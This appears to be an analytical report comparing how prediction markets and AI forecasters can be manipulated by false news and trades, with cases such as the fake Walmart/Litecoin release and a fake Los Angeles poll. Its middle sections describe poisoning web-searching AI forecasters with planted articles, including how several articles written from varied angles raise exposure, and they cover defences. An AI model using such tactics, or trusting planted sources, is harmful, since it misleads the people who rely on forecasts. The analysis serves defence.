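False news can mislead both traders and AI forecasters, so relying on a market price does not remove that risk. But a market pays traders who correct its price, and when many people are trading, it is usually harder to distort than an AI forecast. A market with few active traders may be easier to distort than a well-protected AI forecaster.

### False news also moves prices

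On September 13, 2021, the paid service GlobeNewswire distributed the fake press release about Walmart and Litecoin, and dozens of media outlets repeated it. Litecoin rose by as much as 33% and lost the whole gain within an hour, according to *Litecoin Surges, Then Plunges After Fake News*. Morris (2021) reported in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin* that Litecoin was down on the day by late that morning.

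Anyone who sold near the top profited from the correction, but the reports don't identify these traders. They may not have needed to work out that the story was false, because Walmart (2021) denied it and GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard it. A false story is harder to correct when nobody can issue a quick, believable denial.

Small companies' share prices took much longer to recover. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, studied fraudulent articles that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had uncovered on financial websites. Their 2019 working paper, *Fake News*, covers 171 articles about 47 companies. Share prices of the smallest tenth of companies rose by an average of 8% over the six months after a fake article, then lost the whole gain over the course of a year. Kogan and colleagues found no effect on large companies'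 share prices. They also found evidence that company insiders had positioned themselves to profit from the rise.

Readers seemed unable to tell which articles were fake. After the SEC revealed the fraud, trading in small companies on these websites' news fell by 23.5%, and trading on genuine news fell too. Readers had become more suspicious of all articles, including real ones. A passage filter similarly discards real articles along with invented ones.

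Prediction markets faced a similar test in August 2026, when an unknown company called Median Strategies published an invented poll that gave Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Bass's campaign shared it. Her price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of the company's post, according to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). On Polymarket, where the typical trade that week had been under $10, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour within minutes.

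The prices kept rising. The journalist Dayen reports that Kalshi's price peaked at 67.2 cents, while Polymarket's rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 cents four days after it. The Los Angeles Times then exposed the poll, and Kalshi's price fell. Polymarket's contract had $1.8 million of trading by June, compared with $78 million for Kalshi's, according to DeFi Rate's *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race*. The lower volume may be why Polymarket's price moved further, but other news could also explain some of the rise.

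Michigan Public reports that the 21-year-old behind the poll called it a social experiment, and that neither exchange found any bets by him on the races. Nobody has identified who profited from the correction. Kalshi's spokesman said the markets "barely reacted", which is fair for the first two-cent rise on Kalshi but not for the nine-cent rise on Polymarket. Two other fake polls from the same company had no visible effect on prices.

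### One question, four systems

No published study seems to have tried to manipulate both a prediction market and an AI forecaster on the same question. Rasooly and Rozzi tested only markets, and Zhang and Stadie tested only AI forecasters. The comparison below therefore combines separate experiments with some arithmetic.

Suppose a city council will vote on a new stadium in two months, and the true chance of approval is 50%. The developer wants the published probability to be higher to reassure lenders. He can buy yes shares or plant a false report that an undecided councillor now supports the stadium.

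In a thin market that uses Manifold's pricing rule, with the software holding 10,000 shares of each kind, the developer can raise the price to 55% by staking about $1,055, at an expected loss of $50. A trader who reverses the move must stake about $955 for an expected profit of $50 and wait up to two months for the result. In Rasooly and Rozzi's even smaller markets, about three-quarters of the distortion remained after a week. A $50 profit should attract more attention than the few cents at stake there, but perhaps not much more.

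In a deep market with a million shares of each kind, the same push takes $105,500, and the expected loss is about $5,000. Large exchanges use traders' posted offers instead of this rule, so these figures only indicate the scale. If other traders reversed the push every hour, keeping the price up for a day would cost the developer about $121,000 in expected losses.

**An AI forecaster that searches the open web.** The developer needs only an article that the system will find. Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA Forecaster reversed 63% of opposing forecasts on politics questions, but it searched a small archive and nearly always found the article. With the 21.5% exposure from the dietary-supplement experiment, which used real search results, and a noise floor of 5%, the reversal rate would be

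0.215 × 63% + 0.785 × 5% = 17%.

The true rate for a live system could be anywhere in this range, or outside it.

The developer can improve his chances by telling the same lie from several angles. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, publishing eight near-copies instead of one article raised exposure only from 21% to 28%. Publishing four articles about the invented event, each written from a different angle, raised it from 25% to 59%. For the stadium, one article could be about the councillor, another about a builder hiring staff, and a third about the price of nearby land.

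**An AI forecaster with a controlled archive.** The developer must first get his articles into the archive. If the operator combines passage filtering with partitioned retrieval, four invented articles have almost no effect beyond random variation, but the operator also loses some genuine news. Zhang and Stadie tested the combination on share prices, so the results might differ for a council vote.

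The table rates how well each system resists manipulation. "Measured" means that an experiment or a recorded attack supports the entry, though not on this exact question.

| Yardstick | Thin market | Deep market | AI, open web | AI, controlled archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an attempt costs | Weak: $50 expected loss, $1,055 staked (estimate) | Strong: $5,000 expected loss, $105,500 staked (estimate) | Weak: writing and placing an article (estimate) | Fair: several varied articles that the archive accepts (estimate) |
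| How often it works | Weak: most of an average push remains after a week (measured) | Strong: prices usually recover within a day (measured, few cases) | Weak to fair: 17–63% of opposing forecasts reverse (estimate) | Strong against four invented articles: 11% reverse (measured) |
| How long it lasts | Weak: more than half remains after 60 days (measured) | Strong: minutes to a day (measured, few cases) | Probably weak: as long as searches return the article (estimate) | Fair: until the operator removes the article (estimate) |
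| Whether anyone notices | Fair: trades leave a record, but a small push looks ordinary (estimate) | Strong for sudden pushes, fair for slow ones (measured, few cases) | Weak unless the operator keeps the sources (estimate) | Strong if the operator logs every passage (estimate) |
| Who gains by correcting it | Fair: a trader expects $50 (estimate) | Strong: a trader expects $5,000 (estimate) | Weak: only the operator, through its reputation (estimate) | Weak: only the operator, through its reputation (estimate) |

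The market experiments measured how many points a price moved, while the AI experiments counted forecasts that switched sides, so a 5-point price move is not equivalent to a reversed forecast. A manipulator may not need a reversal. Lu and Zhang note that shifting an AI forecast by 20 points would already be valuable to someone trying to manipulate a market or influence policy.

### Why an article can do more damage than a trade

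A trade directly moves the price in one market. In the Iowa experiment, trades in one market hardly affected the other market on the same election. A false article can mislead every AI forecaster that finds it and the traders who read it.

Polymarket's website shows how this can happen. It displays AI-written news timelines beside its markets. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) examined these timelines in 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. They contained 353 web addresses for nonexistent Associated Press stories and cited the Pravda network more than a thousand times. One entry reported that the United States and Iran had reached a deal and credited the Financial Times, but the link went to a Pravda site that had distorted the newspaper's report that the two sides were "edging closer".

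The search results behind the timelines come from Linkup, a company that sells web search to developers of AI applications. If an AI forecaster used the same service, one false page could affect both its forecast and the traders' view of the news. The forecast and the price might then agree because they shared a source.

A false price can also spread through the news. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examined price moves of at least 5 points that came with unusually one-sided trading. In the three days after such a move, news articles cited the market's odds about 33% more often than normal for that market. Real events may have caused both the trading and the coverage. Even so, a false price can remain in a news article long after traders have corrected it.

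Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much money must be traded to move a price by 5 points and have the press cite it. They divided the typical trading behind such a move by the chance of a citation within seven days. For example, $20,000 of trading with a 2.5% chance of a citation gives $800,000, and so does $200,000 with a 25% chance. Their estimates were similar for obscure and prominent markets, at about $0.7–1.0 million, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but journalists seldom cite them. A presidential campaign could afford to trade this much, and a manipulator would usually lose much less than the amount traded.

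Anyone suspicious of a Polymarket trade can look it up on a public blockchain. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) lists several studies that used these records to flag suspicious wallets or price moves. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend the blockchain over Polymarket's own trade feed, which often mislabels buys and sells. Outsiders can't check an AI forecast this way unless the operator has kept and published its sources.

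Corrections also reach markets and AI forecasters differently. When Walmart denied the Litecoin story, everyone who held Litecoin had a reason to sell. An AI forecaster has to run again and find the denial, and it may find the original story as well. When Zhang and Stadie added a second invented article arguing the opposite of the first, the reversal rate fell from 80% to 41%, still well above the noise floor of 17%. A clear retraction would probably work better, but they did not test one.

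### Which to rely on

If there is no market, an AI forecaster with a controlled archive is the safer choice, as long as the archive covers the subject. The archive may contain almost nothing relevant to a local or specialised question, so the user may have to search the web and check every article that strongly affects the forecast. In the stadium example, calling the councillor would be more useful than running the forecaster another ten times.

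A thinly traded market is worth consulting, but its price should have little influence on the final forecast. Even high trading volume does not guarantee accuracy. Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship between volume and accuracy for shorter ones.

For a deep market, the price is usually the best starting point. A user who doesn't need an immediate answer can take the median price over the past day instead of the latest price. If the price was 50% for 23 hours and a manipulator held it at 60% for one hour, the median is still 50%. Using the median protects against brief attacks, but not against someone rich enough to keep buying. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* cites a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised his odds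 on Polymarket, although a large bet doesn't prove manipulation.

Short deadlines make AI forecasts easier to manipulate. When given the false article, Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA Forecaster reversed 53% of the forecasts that had opposed the article for share prices seven days ahead, and 38% for those 30 days ahead. For their version of xAI's Grok system, the rates were 95% and 39%. Users should therefore be especially careful with a forecast for the next few days that depends on one new report.

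Markets also have problems near a deadline. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared Kalshi's prices during NBA basketball games with win probabilities calculated from the play. When the calculated probability changed by 10 points in a minute, the price changed by only about 6.4 points in that minute. Prices took longer to adjust when liquidity was low. A price that is slightly wrong just after real news may simply not have finished adjusting. For contracts that settle within minutes, users should also check whether the result depends on a single reading that a trader could influence, as it did in Polymarket's Bitcoin contract.

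On politically charged questions, neither type of forecast is safe on its own. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, false articles reversed more AI forecasts about politics than about any other subject. Markets can also be wrong. Shortly before the Los Angeles primary, Kalshi gave Spencer Pratt a 78% chance of advancing and Nithya Raman 31%, but Raman advanced instead. Events with a 22% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone does not prove the price was wrong, but the gap between Pratt's odds and the polls was a good reason to investigate.

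Polls can serve as a third source alongside the market and the AI forecast if someone has checked them. The New York Times and the poll tracker FiftyPlusOne kept the fake Los Angeles poll out of their databases because the company had not disclosed basic information, such as who ran it. An AI forecaster could use only polls from databases like these. However, FiftyPlusOne's head of research admitted that a fake poll might have got in if the pollster had given plausible answers to her questions.

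### Using disagreement as an alarm

A gap between an AI forecast and a market price can reveal manipulation of either one, but only if the AI made its forecast without seeing the price. A change in the gap is better evidence than the gap itself, because the two may always have differed for innocent reasons, such as a model that overestimates the chance of a yes or a contract with an unusual rule.

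Suppose that last week the AI forecast for the stadium was 48% and the price was 52%. Today they are 49% and 62%, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 13. If each AI forecast is the average of nine runs, as in the earlier example, random variation between the two weeks has a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. The AI's randomness is therefore unlikely to explain a 9-point change. What to check next depends on which number moved:

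- **Only the price moved.** Look for recent news, compare the price on another exchange, and see whether a few accounts did most of the buying. If nothing explains the move, wait a few hours or use last week's price.
- **Only the AI forecast moved.** Trace the change to the passage that caused it, and verify that report before using the forecast.
- **Both moved the same way.** The gap may stay the same, so the alarm won't go off. The news may be real, or the same false story may have fooled both. Confirm any decisive event with someone who has direct knowledge of it.

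An alarm that reacts to every sharp price move would go off far too often. In two years of Polymarket data, Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 moves of at least 5 points with one-sided trading, which they don't treat as evidence of manipulation.

If manipulation is rare, even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose manipulation affects one week in 100, and the detector catches 80% of those cases but also goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks. Over 10,000 weeks, it would go off in 80 manipulated weeks and 495 ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, so an alarm is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of guilt.

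### When to average them

If neither the AI forecast nor the market price has been manipulated, and their errors differ, their average will usually be more accurate than either. If each has a typical error of 10 points, the average has a typical error of about 7 points when the errors are unrelated and 8.7 points when their correlation is 0.5.

Equal weights are a bad idea when one forecast is much worse than the other. If a thin market has a typical error of 20 points and the AI forecaster 10, a simple average has a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the market a fifth of the weight reduces the error to 8.9 points. The user can estimate these errors from past questions of the same kind.

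The AI forecaster may also add nothing to the market price, so this is worth checking. Alur and colleagues cite a language model that saw the market price but still scored 0.109, worse than the price's 0.096.

Averaging the market and the AI forecast also limits the damage if someone manipulates only one of them. In the next table, the two have equal weights, and both would be correct without the attack.

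| What happens | Error in the price | Error in the AI forecast | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader pushes the price | 5 points | 0 | 2.5 |
| A false article misleads only the AI | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| The same article misleads both | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| A trader pushes a price that the AI mostly copies | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

When a false article misleads only the AI, the average of the AI forecast and the market price is still much worse than the price alone. So a user who sees a sudden gap between the two should investigate it before averaging them. A published average of 60% would hide that one forecast was 50% and the other 70%.

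With a third independent forecast, the median is safer than the average. If the market gives 50%, human forecasters give 52% and a misled AI gives 70%, the average is about 57% but the median is 52%. The median fails if the human forecasters and the AI have read the same false article.
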